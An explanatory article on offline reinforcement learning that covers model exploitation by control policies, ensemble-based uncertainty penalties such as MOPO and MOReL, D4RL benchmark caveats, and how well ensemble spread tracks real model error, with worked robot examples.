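# Ensemble uncertainty as a reward penalty for safe offline control

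## What is offline control, and why can a learned model mislead it?

Offline control means learning a controller for a machine, a course of treatment or some other process from recorded data alone. The learning program receives a fixed log of what earlier controllers did and what followed, and never tries an action on the real system. The controller is used only after training ends. Engineers use this approach where trial and error would be too expensive or put someone at risk. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) name robotics, driving and medicine as examples, and point out that a half-trained controller cannot be used on a patient.

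One way to use such a log is to fit a model of how the system responds and then train the controller in that model. But the model is reliable only where the log has data, and training for the highest reward tends to steer the controller into situations where the model is wrong. A family of methods that appeared in 2020 counters this by training an ensemble of several models and lowering the reward wherever their predictions disagree.

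### The decision problem

Take a two-legged walking robot with six motorised joints and a log of its past walks. Many times a second the controller reads the robot's joint angles and speeds and sets six torques. Reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that deals with such repeated choices, describes the problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP, with six parts:

- S, the set of states. A state s is everything about the robot that matters for what happens next, here its posture and its speeds.
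- A, the set of actions. An action a is one setting of the six torques.
- T(s′ | s, a), the dynamics: the probability that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that nothing earlier than s and a affects this probability.
- r(s, a), the reward, a number for each step. For the robot it might be forward speed.
- μ₀, the distribution of starting states.
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

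A policy π is the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with set probabilities. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one walk, and RL looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a robot that receives a reward of 1 on every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. Q(s, a) gives the expected return when the robot first takes action a and then follows the policy, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]. Many algorithms learn an estimate of Q and shift the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. If an action's estimate is too high, which is called value overestimation, the policy shifts towards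 that action and the error also raises the estimates for earlier states.

### Learning from a log

In ordinary, online RL, the policy acts on the real system, and the next version of the policy learns from the results. In offline RL, the algorithm instead learns from a fixed set of transitions (s, a, r, s′). The policy or mixture of policies that produced them is called the behaviour policy. Nobody needs to know what the behaviour policy was. For example, the log of walks might come from three old controllers and an engineer with a joystick. Older papers call this problem "batch RL".

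The algorithm's ability to learn depends first on coverage, meaning which states and actions the log contains. If the log includes walking but never running, it may contain no evidence that running is possible. Levine and colleagues assume adequate coverage, and they acknowledge that they know of no useful formal condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy.

A subtler difficulty remains even when coverage is decent. To beat the behaviour policy, the new policy has to act differently from it, so the algorithm must predict the results of behaviour that the log does not show. Ordinary machine learning assumes that a predictor will face the same kind of data in use as in training. That assumption fails here because the new policy takes different actions, which lead to different states, and the predictor has to work on both. This mismatch is called distribution shift.

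Levine and colleagues use a result about imitation to show how much damage the shift can do. Suppose every state in the log is labeled with the best possible action, and a policy trained to copy those labels errs with probability ε on states like the logged ones. Over a walk of H steps, the best available bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner can instead collect labels for the states its own policy visits, the bound grows only as Hε. For a walk of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in ten thousand, the bounds are 100 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring constant factors. The first bound is larger because a single mistake can put the robot in a posture that no logged walk contains, where the error rate ε no longer holds and the policy may keep making mistakes until the walk ends.

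### The model as a simulator

Model-based methods learn a simulator from the log and use it to train the policy. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), one of the two papers that introduced the family of penalty methods, builds on the following procedure. A neural network called the dynamics model, T̂, learns to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action, using supervised learning on the logged transitions. Starting from a state in the log, the program lets the current policy choose an action, uses the model to predict the next state and reward, and repeats this for k steps to produce a simulated sequence called a rollout. The program stores the simulated transitions separately from the real ones, and the policy trains on a mixture of both.

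A learned model lets the policy practise steps that the log never shows, as often as it needs to, without the risk of a real robot falling over. Yu and colleagues point out that the model learns from every transition, even when rewards are rare, and that training it by supervised learning is more stable than learning values from other estimated values.

Rollouts also compound errors, since each prediction becomes the input to the next. Levine and colleagues give a bound that shows how quickly. Write Ĵ(π) for a policy's return in the model, R for the largest possible reward, m for the model's average error on logged data, and p for the difference between the new policy and the behaviour policy. Both differences use total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Then

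J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − 2γR(m + 2p)/(1 − γ)² − 4Rp/(1 − γ)

The policy difference p appears next to the model error m because a policy that departs further from the logged behaviour reaches states where the model errs more. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² makes the bound loose. It equals 10,000 when γ = 0.99, so with R = 1 a model error of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 198, even for a policy identical to the behaviour policy. Returns in that problem range from −100 to 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The shortfall is usually smaller in practice, but this worst case explains why many methods keep rollouts short and start them from logged states.

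### How a policy exploits the model

The bound covers errors that accumulate by bad luck. Optimisation adds something worse, because it selects for errors. Suppose the walking robot's reward on each step is the forward speed it reaches, in metres per second. The log holds thousands of careful steps at up to half torque, with the robot upright throughout, and in that data more torque always meant more speed. It holds no example of full torque. The model extends the pattern and predicts that a robot at full torque lunges forward at 3 metres per second and keeps going. On the real system the robot does reach that speed, for one step, and then falls on its face and stays there. With γ = 0.99 the two policies compare like this:

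| Policy | Return in the model | Return on the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Careful steps at speed 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Lunge at full torque | 300 | 3 |

Training in the model settles on the lunge. If the model had instead wrongly predicted a fall, the policy would only have avoided a harmless action. Training favors actions whose outcomes the model overestimates over those it underestimates, so the trained policy tends to rely on the model's optimistic errors. This is called model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) treats it as the direct form that distribution shift takes in model-based offline RL. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a gap C, the most by which the return in the model can exceed the real return. For the lunge, the gap is 297.

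*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a stricter definition, based on rankings instead of sizes. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true dynamics rank them the other way round, as in the table. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. Restricting the choice to a finite list of policies does not guarantee that reversals are avoided. However, the definition counts reversals of any size, including trivial ones that do no harm. For a relaxed version of the definition, the paper derives a planning horizon within which exploitation cannot occur.

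Exploitation is always a risk, but it is much worse on some datasets than others. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), the other founding paper of the family, cites an earlier proof that fitting a model to a log and planning in it without safeguards can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. Yet Yu and colleagues found that their unprotected base method, designed for online use, did surprisingly well on recorded data and clearly beat a comparable method without a model.

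### What the next trial would have corrected

An online learner makes the same mistake but corrects it, because trying the overrated action produces the data that the model lacked. The robot lunges and falls, and the transition from "upright, full torque" to "on the ground" enters the data. When the model is refit, the lunge's predicted return drops sharply from 300, and the policy goes back to stepping. An offline learner collects no new data, so the lunge's predicted return stays at 300 until the policy is run on the real robot.

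Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, isolated this effect on 31 simulated tasks. They trained one agent online with DreamerV3, a method that trains its policy entirely inside a learned model. A second agent trained offline on all the data the first had collected. A third received the same batches in the same order as the online agent and differed from it only in the random starting weights of its networks. Both offline agents tended to do worse. In a small maze, only the online agent reached the goal. The states along its final path had a median of 650 visits in the data, against 54.5 and 37 for the paths of the offline agents. All three agents had the same data, so an overall shortage of data cannot explain the difference. The online agent had collected data that corrected its own mistakes, but few of those corrections applied to the mistakes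 the offline agents made.

Giving an offline agent the online agent's model throughout training did not fully close the gap, so part of the problem lies in the policy rather than the model. Adding new interaction equal to about 6% of the offline dataset was enough to match the online agent's performance, but strictly offline control allows no new interaction. DreamerV3 also has no penalty for uncertainty, so these experiments measure the problem before any remedy is applied.

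### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers on offline control use "safe" for three different properties:

- No worse than the behaviour policy: the new policy's expected return on the real system is at least that of the policy that made the log.
- Staying where the model is reliable: the policy keeps to states and actions for which the data support the model's predictions.
- Keeping harm below a stated limit: a separate measure of damage, such as the expected number of falls, stays within a fixed budget.

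Kidambi and colleagues prove a version of the "no worse" property, up to error terms that shrink with more data and better optimisation, by steering the policy away from regions where the model is not known to be accurate. Neither property implies a limit on harm. If the old controller fell on every tenth walk, a policy that is no worse in return may fall just as often. The model can even be very accurate about falls if the log contains many of them, so keeping the policy where the model is reliable does not necessarily prevent falls.

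### D4RL, the common yardstick

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from one benchmark, *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which includes sets of recorded transitions and the simulators that produced them. The simulator stands in for the real system, so the algorithm cannot use it during training, and researchers use it only afterwards to test the finished policy. Fu and colleagues call this a compromise, because testing on real machines is hard to standardise and estimating a policy's quality from logs alone was not yet reliable enough.

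The most important tasks here are HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, simulated bodies that move in a vertical plane. Walker2d is close to the running example, with seven body parts and torques on six hinges, according to *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023). Hopper has a single leg. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with a state of 17 numbers and an action of 6, according to the Farama Foundation's *simple v0* dataset page. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the aim is to move forward as fast as possible without falling.

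Each body comes with several datasets, which differ in the behaviour policy:

- "Random" holds a million transitions from an untrained policy.
- "Medium" holds a million from a policy whose training stopped early, at roughly a third of expert performance by the account in *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025).
- "Medium-replay" holds everything recorded while that medium policy was learning. It is much smaller, but more varied.
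- "Medium-expert" holds two million transitions, half of them from an expert.

Some papers add a purely "expert" dataset. For a model-based method, the variety of the data matters as much as its quality, because a narrow log of excellent walks gives the model no data on anything else.

The score rescales the average return so that 0 matches a policy acting at random and 100 matches an expert trained online:

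score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

The reference returns below are those in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022); the dataset sizes are from the original release.

| Task | Return at score 0 | Return at score 100 | Transitions in medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −280.18 | 12,135.0 | 101,000 |
| Hopper | −20.27 | 3,234.3 | 200,920 |
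| Walker2d | 1.63 | 4,592.3 | 100,930 |

A HalfCheetah policy with an average return of 6,000 thus scores 100 × 6,280.18 / 12,415.18, or about 50.6. Some policies outperform the expert and score above 100. The score can be used to compare a policy with the one that made the log, but it reflects harm only indirectly because it doesn't count falls or damage separately.

Scores from different versions of the datasets (v0, v1 and v2) are not comparable. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) traces some conflicting results in the literature to papers that compared their own v2 scores with other people's v0 scores. For TD3+BC, a simple method without a dynamics model, *d3rlpy* (2021) lists a published score of 99.5 on the v0 version of Hopper-medium, while the documentation of robomimic, a code library for robot learning, lists 61.0 on v2. The algorithm was the same, but the v2 release had changed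 the Hopper data. The robomimic developers suspect that a newer version of the physics simulator also shifted some of their HalfCheetah results.

Newer software has not solved the problem. *Minari* (2026), which describes a successor library, reports that the original datasets depend on unmaintained code and that nobody can regenerate them exactly. The replacements follow the same principles, but the Farama Foundation warns on its *D4RL* page that not all of them are the same as the originals, so a score on a Minari dataset needs baselines from that same dataset.

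## How does the spread of an ensemble measure what the models do not know?

An offline learner cannot try an action to find out whether its model is wrong about it, so it must judge the model's reliability from the log alone. A single network's prediction does not show how much data supports it, because the network outputs a next state for every input. The penalty methods therefore train several networks on the same log and compare their predictions. These end up close together where the log contains enough data to determine what happens next, and can end up far apart where it does not.

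The comparison has to separate two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system itself, such as play in a worn joint, which more data cannot remove. Model exploitation depends on epistemic uncertainty. For instance, the robot's fall after the lunge is quite predictable, but the log has no example of it. Noisy outcomes that appear thousands of times in the log do no comparable harm, because the model can learn how often each one occurs.

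### A network that predicts its own error

The ensemble's members are usually probabilistic neural networks. Each network outputs the mean μ and variance σ² of a Gaussian distribution for each component of the next state. HalfCheetah's state has 17 components, so the network has 34 outputs, plus two more if it also predicts the reward, as MOPO's models do.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train each network by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the weights until the observed outcomes are as probable as possible under the predicted distributions. For one observed value y, the loss is, up to a constant,

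loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term grows with the error, and grows faster when the predicted variance is small. The first term grows with the predicted variance. Suppose the network's root-mean-square error in some region is 0.2. Its average loss there is −0.30 if it predicts a variance of 0.01, −1.11 at 0.04 and −0.79 at 0.16. The loss is lowest at 0.04, the square of 0.2, so the network learns the size of its own errors without anyone labelling them.

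This works only where there are transitions to learn from. The loss has no term for inputs outside the log, so nothing controls the variance there. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) observed that the predicted variance on unfamiliar states occasionally collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity. They therefore bounded it smoothly between the lowest and highest variances that the network output on the training data. This prevents extreme values, but it also means that the predicted variance at a wholly unfamiliar input cannot rise much above that of the noisiest case in the log.

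### Why the members agree near the data and drift apart elsewhere

An ensemble repeats this training N times, often with N = 5. All members have the same architecture and learn from the same log, but each starts from different random weights and goes through the transitions in a different order. Some methods also use the bootstrap, which gives each member its own resample of the log, drawn with replacement. A resample contains on average only about 63% of the log's distinct transitions. Chua and colleagues used the bootstrap, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their results worse and that random weights and shuffling gave enough variety.

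Near a logged transition, a member with a wrong prediction has a high loss, so training moves all the members' predictions towards the same value. Away from the logged transitions, training doesn't correct predictions directly, and each network's output depends partly on its initial weights. Many different functions fit the log about equally well, and each member is one of them, so their predictions can differ where there is no data.

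Small experiments show the effect. Chua and colleagues trained two networks on 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, with a wide gap in the middle that held no points. The fitted curves agreed near the data and tended to diverge elsewhere. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained an ensemble on data from a gambling task with two levers, only one of which had been pulled. The members' estimates of the average payout were close together for that lever and spread out for the other, whose estimated uncertainty was about ten times as large.

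The members of an ensemble can still agree on inputs far from the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles to recognise handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. As desired, the combined predictions became less confident on letters as the ensemble grew. Yet the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. A large spread shows that at least some members are wrong, but members can also agree on a wrong prediction, because networks with the same architecture and data can extrapolate in the same way. If all five members make the same mistake about the full-torque lunge, the spread is small even though the model is badly wrong there.

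The spread can be interpreted more or less literally. Ni and colleagues treat the ensemble as an approximate posterior, a probability distribution over the models that could have produced the log, in which each member has probability 1/N. Under that interpretation, the spread approximates how unsure a rational observer should be. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method non-Bayesian, and add that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to be robust when the inputs shift away from the training data. Five networks are a small sample of all the models that fit a log, so it seems safer to use the spread to compare state-action pairs than to read it as an error bar in metres per second.

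### From prediction to control

Chua and colleagues combined these parts in an online method called PETS. At each step, a planner proposes many sequences of actions and simulates each one from 20 copies of the current state, advancing each copy with predictions sampled from the ensemble's members. The planner scores a sequence by its average reward over the copies, carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. On HalfCheetah, PETS reached performance similar to that of Soft Actor-Critic, a leading model-free method, with an eighth of the data.

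The same paper compared four kinds of model on several control tasks. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on all but the simplest task. A single probabilistic network came next overall, followed by an ensemble of plain networks that output only a mean, and then a single plain network. Predicting a variance therefore helped, and so did training several networks. The choice of model mattered more than how the planner carried uncertainty forward.

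PETS averages over uncertainty rather than penalising it, so an action sequence with scattered outcomes scores worse only if the bad outcomes lower the average. Chua and colleagues suggested using epistemic uncertainty to guide exploration, so that an online learner seeks out actions on which the ensemble members disagree, because trying them is informative. The offline methods instead avoid those actions. Both uses require separating epistemic uncertainty from noise. An online learner that mistakes noise for missing knowledge keeps choosing noisy actions that teach it nothing, and an offline learner that makes the same mistake avoids noisy actions whose results the model already predicts well.

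### Splitting the total variance

The two parts come out of one short calculation. Suppose a program picks a member i at random and then draws the next value s′ from that member's distribution, which has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². MOPO generates every step of its rollouts in this way. For a fixed member, the average of s′² is μᵢ² + σᵢ². Averaging over the members and subtracting the square of the overall mean μ* gives the variance of s′:

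Var(s′) = (1/N) Σ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ*²

Since the average of μᵢ² minus μ*² is just the variance of the means, this equals

Var(s′) = (1/N) Σ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ*)²

The first sum is the mean of the predicted variances, which is the aleatoric part. The second is the variance of the predicted means, which is the epistemic part. This identity is the law of total variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the expression before the rearrangement to merge an ensemble's predictions into a single Gaussian. Chua and colleagues apply the same split to whole rollouts by assigning each simulated copy to one ensemble member for the whole rollout. The aleatoric part is then the variance among copies that share a member, averaged over the members, and the epistemic part is the variance between the members' averages.

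Suppose five members predict the walking robot's forward speed one step ahead, in metres per second, in two cases. The first is an ordinary stride, and the log holds thousands of these. The second is a push-off from a deep crouch, which appears in no logged walk. Every member outputs a variance of 0.04 in both cases, or a standard deviation of 0.2.

| | Ordinary stride (near the data) | Deep crouch (far from the data) |
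|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 1.00, 1.02, 0.98, 1.01, 0.99 | 0.4, 1.6, 1.0, 2.0, 0.0 |
| Average of the means | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.0002 | 0.544 |
| Total variance | 0.0402 | 0.584 |
| Epistemic standard deviation | 0.014 | 0.74 |

The average prediction is 1.00 in both cases, so training a policy on averages alone would favor the crouch as much as the stride. The epistemic standard deviation rises about fifty-fold, from 0.014 to 0.74, while the aleatoric part stays the same. Epistemic uncertainty makes up half a percent of the total variance near the data and 93% far from it.

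The labels are only as accurate as the predicted variances. Each σᵢ² estimates the system's noise where the log has enough data to fit it, but is almost arbitrary elsewhere. Even near the data, it can include other errors. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the benchmark simulators they used are deterministic, so the true aleatoric variance is zero. Any variance a member learns from such a log must reflect how badly its own mean fits the data.

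### The competing estimators

A penalty needs one number u(s, a) for each state and action, and researchers have extracted that number from the ensemble in several ways. Lu and colleagues brought most of them together in one notation:

- **Standard deviation of the means:** the square root of the epistemic variance above. Ni and colleagues use this as their measure of uncertainty.
- **Total ensemble variance**, or its square root: the aleatoric and epistemic parts together.
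- **Largest pairwise difference:** the greatest distance between the mean predictions of any two members, maxᵢⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖. Kidambi and colleagues compute this in MOReL and classify a state and action as unknown when it exceeds a threshold.
- **Largest predicted variance**, or largest predicted standard deviation: the output of whichever member predicts the most noise. The means play no part. MOPO uses this one.
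- **Variance of log-likelihoods:** the program draws a next state from one member, computes the log of the probability density that every member assigns to it, and takes the variance of those numbers. It comes from LOMPO, an offline method for camera images.
- **Leave-one-out KL divergence:** the program sets one random member aside, merges the others into a single Gaussian and measures how far the member's distribution lies from the merged one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they separate. This estimator comes from online RL.

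The measures give these values in the robot example. The log-likelihoods use a sampled speed of 1.00 in both cases. For the KL divergence, the merged Gaussian has the mean and total variance of the remaining members, and the range covers every choice of which member to set aside.

| Estimator | Stride | Crouch | Crouch ÷ stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the means | 0.014 | 0.74 | 52 |
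| Total ensemble variance | 0.0402 | 0.584 | 15 |
| Total ensemble standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.76 | 3.8 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.04 | 2.0 | 50 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.000004 | 24 | about 6 million |
| Leave-one-out KL divergence | 0.00001 to 0.008 | 0.97 to 2.6 | depends on the member |

The standard deviation of the means and the largest pairwise difference behave almost identically here. The total standard deviation varies much less, because the constant noise of 0.2 keeps it high near the data. Using it penalizes the learner on every ordinary stride for noise that the model has already captured. Using the variance instead of the standard deviation doesn't change the ranking of states and actions, but makes the largest penalties much larger relative to the small ones, which can change what the policy learns.

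The log-likelihood estimator reacts strongly but erratically. If the sampled speed for the crouch is 2.00 instead of 1.00, the value rises from 24 to 364. For the stride, a sample of 1.20, one predicted standard deviation from the average, raises it from 0.000004 to 0.005. The leave-one-out divergence similarly depends on which member the program sets aside. With either estimator, the same state and action can receive very different penalties from one calculation to the next.

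The measured spread also depends on the number of models in the ensemble. Adding a model can never lower a maximum, so the largest pairwise difference and the largest predicted variance tend to grow with the ensemble. When Lu and colleagues varied the number of models, the distributions of both estimators and of the leave-one-out divergence shifted, while the ensemble variance and standard deviation were far more stable. A penalty strength tuned on a small ensemble may therefore need retuning on a larger one. The count is also easy to misread, because the penalty and the rollouts may use different numbers of models. MOPO's program trains seven models and takes the maximum for the penalty over all seven, but generates rollouts from only the five that predict best on held-out data. MOReL uses four models for both purposes.

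In practice the state has many components, so each estimator also needs a rule for combining them. The pairwise difference uses Euclidean distance, and MOPO takes the square root of the sum of the squared predicted spreads. With such rules, a component with a wide numerical range, such as a joint's speed, can outweigh one with a narrow range, such as its angle.

Frauenknecht and colleagues add further measures of epistemic uncertainty, including the average KL divergence between each member's distribution and the mixture of all members' distributions. Another is the variance of the members' means around a weighted average that gives more weight to members with a smaller predicted variance. In the robot example, all members predict the same variance, so the weights are equal and this variance is again 0.544 for the crouch.

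### What MOPO penalised

The usual summary of the penalty methods, that they lower the reward where the models disagree, describes MOReL's detector but not MOPO's penalty. MOPO computes

u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖

where Σᵢ holds member i's predicted spread for every component, and Yu and colleagues describe u as the largest standard deviation in the ensemble. Their policy trains on the predicted reward minus λu, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the robot's reward is its forward speed and λ = 1, the stride and the crouch both keep a reward of 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.80, and the policy has no reason to prefer the stride. With the standard deviation of the means as u, the stride would keep 0.99 and the crouch only 0.26.

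Yu and colleagues chose this estimator to capture both kinds of uncertainty, and took the largest value instead of the average to be conservative. They argued that bootstrap ensembles estimate the mean consistently, and that a learned variance can in theory recover the true aleatoric uncertainty if the model has the right form. This argument only weakly supports the formula, which uses the ensemble only to take a maximum and leaves out the disagreement between the means. They acknowledge that the estimator has no theoretical guarantee and defend it by its results.

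Those results include a direct comparison with disagreement, measured as the largest distance of any member's mean from the ensemble's average. Two of the four tasks come from D4RL. In the other two, the log contains ordinary running, but the reward is for a new behavior. The cheetah must jump while it runs, and a four-legged "ant" must run at an angle of 30 degrees. The figures are average returns over six training runs, with standard deviations.

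| Penalty | HalfCheetah medium-replay | Walker2d medium-replay | Cheetah jump | Ant at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Disagreement of the means | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| No penalty | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |

On the D4RL tasks the two penalties perform about equally, and on HalfCheetah the unpenalised version matches them on average. On the new tasks both penalties do much better than no penalty. The predicted standard deviation scores higher than disagreement there, but by less than one standard deviation of the runs that used the disagreement penalty, so six runs are weak evidence that it is better. Replacing the maximum over the ensemble members with the average also made little difference. On the jumping task the returns were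 4,141 and 4,166, over three runs each.

So the estimator works better than the robot example suggests. One likely reason is that real predicted variances do not stay at 0.04. In a deterministic simulator, they reflect how well each member fits the data, so they tend to be larger where the log has little data or the motion is hard to predict. Outside the log, they vary arbitrarily between members, and the maximum is high if any member's variance happens to be high. The penalty is therefore an indirect and fragile signal of missing data, because it fails whenever all the members output a low variance for an unfamiliar state.

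Later papers describe this choice differently. Lu and colleagues call the estimator "max aleatoric" and count it among the heuristics that these methods use in practice, although their theory calls for a penalty based on the distance between the model and the true dynamics. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute each member's predicted variance to process noise and the disagreement between members to missing data. By that account, MOPO's formula measures the wrong quantity for preventing exploitation. Other papers do not draw this distinction. In one experiment, Ni and colleagues cite MOPO as an example of penalising uncertainty but use the standard deviation of the members' means as their own penalty. *MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adopts MOPO's approach as the standard one and describes the penalty as the uncertainty in predicting the next state, which could mean either the predicted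 variance or the disagreement.

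## How closely does ensemble spread follow the models' real errors?

A penalty protects the policy only if it is large where the model is wrong. Researchers can't check this during offline training, because the real error is unknown, but on a benchmark they can compare the model's predicted next state with the one the true simulator produces.

Ensemble spread can match the models' errors only in rank, so that states and actions with a larger spread have larger errors, or also in size, so that a spread of 0.1 means errors of about 0.1. A correct ranking is often enough for a penalty, since the coefficient λ can make up for a spread that is too small by a constant factor.

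### Two tests on benchmark data

Lu and colleagues compared the estimators in two experiments on HalfCheetah and Hopper. In the first, they trained an ensemble on one D4RL dataset and tested it on datasets that other policies had produced in the same environment. For example, an ensemble trained on medium data predicted the transitions of a random policy. For each transition, they computed every estimator and the mean squared error of the predicted next state.

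The second experiment tested the ensemble on the states that a policy reaches when it exploits the model. Lu and colleagues trained policies in the model without a penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They ran these policies in the model and recorded the uncertainty at every step. Then they loaded each state and action from these runs into the true simulator and compared its next state with the model's prediction. Because the simulator restarted from the model's state each time, the comparison measured the error of a single step, excluding errors accumulated from earlier steps.

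The table gives Spearman rank correlations between estimator and error, averaged over the datasets. A value of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Estimator | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
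| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out KL divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first three estimators perform about equally well, with the ensemble standard deviation slightly ahead. The last two are weak almost everywhere. Lu and colleagues think this is because both depend on the exact shape of each member's predicted distribution, which is hard to learn accurately. The KL divergence also came from online RL, where there is much less data.

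The fall from 0.82 to 0.61 on HalfCheetah matters most, because the penalty is meant to stop policies from exploiting the models' errors. Even 0.61 may overstate how well the spread follows error once the penalty is in use, because the policies in this test were trained without it. Training with the penalty can steer a policy towards errors that the spread misses, since those errors can raise the predicted reward without raising the penalty.

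The size of the spread follows the error less closely than its rank does. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relation is to a straight line, was between 0.52 and 0.64 for the ensemble standard deviation.

### Error and distance from the data

On the same simulated rollouts, Lu and colleagues found that the spread picked out large prediction errors better than it picked out steps far from the log. They marked the 10% of steps with the largest prediction errors and, separately, the 10% farthest from any logged state and action. For each group, they measured the probability that a marked step has a larger spread than an unmarked one. For the ensemble standard deviation, this probability was 0.90 for the large errors and 0.79 for the large distances. The gap was much smaller for the top 1%, at 0.93 against 0.90.

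This mostly supports using spread as the penalty. A model can predict accurately some way beyond its data, for instance when the robot walks slightly faster than in any logged walk, and a penalty on spread still lets the policy use such behavior. In the rollouts, errors also spiked instead of growing steadily with distance, and the model could return to accurate predictions after a spike. But the same result means the spread can be small very far from the logged data. Lu and colleagues link this to a known weakness of neural networks, which can map distant inputs to nearly the same internal features.

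Adding a distance term to ensemble disagreement does not reliably improve the ranking of errors. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) combined the two with equal weights, which slightly improved the ranking in the family of models used to develop the score. When the combined score was applied unchanged to two other families, the rank correlation fell from 0.776 with disagreement alone to 0.756 in one, and from 0.417 to 0.388 in the other. Distance alone reached 0.521 and 0.140.

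### How all the members can be wrong together

Members that share an architecture and a log can all make the same mistake, and a short identity shows what the spread then misses. Let y be the true next value, μᵢ the prediction of member i and μ* the average prediction. Then

(1/N) Σ (μᵢ − y)² = (μ* − y)² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ*)²

The left side is the members' average squared error. The last term is the squared spread, and the term before it is the members' shared error. The spread can therefore never exceed the members' typical error, but the error can exceed the spread by any amount. A penalty needs the opposite bound, because it ought to be at least as large as the error.

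On the step after a full-torque lunge, for example, the real walking robot is lying on the ground with a speed of 0. No logged walk contains a fall, so all five members predict that the robot keeps going. By contrast, the members' predictions differ for the push-off from a deep crouch, where we assume the true speed is 1.0.

| | After the lunge | Deep crouch |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted speeds | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 | 0.4, 1.6, 1.0, 2.0, 0.0 |
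| True speed | 0 | 1.0 |
| Error of the average prediction | 3.0 | 0 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Members' typical error (root mean square) | 3.0 | 0.74 |
| Reward after penalty, λ = 1 | 2.94 | 0.26 |

The penalty removes most of the reward for the crouch, where the average prediction is correct, and almost none of the reward for the lunge, where the prediction is badly wrong. Raising λ to 10 would leave the lunge with a reward of 2.37 and lower the crouch's to −6.4. Adding ensemble members trained the same way would not help either, because they would make the same mistake.

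Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that ensemble estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete for this reason. They trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. Regularisation, which keeps networks from fitting overly complicated functions, stopped the members from following the oscillations. The members agreed closely there even though their average prediction was wrong, and the ensemble's predicted noise included this shared error. This may be why MOPO's estimator, which uses only the predicted noise, correlates with error at all.

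Ensembles trained without the bootstrap also miss some of the variation between models that would come from training on different logs. This gap is probably less serious, because ensembles capture the variation that comes from randomness in training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that this randomness accounted for most of the variation between models in its experiments.

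### A robot model with the right ranking and the wrong size

The difference between ranking errors and matching their size is clearest in work on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a five-member ensemble on the robot's joint and body measurements. They reported that the ensemble's spread, which they use as a reward penalty, closely follows the trend of the prediction error.

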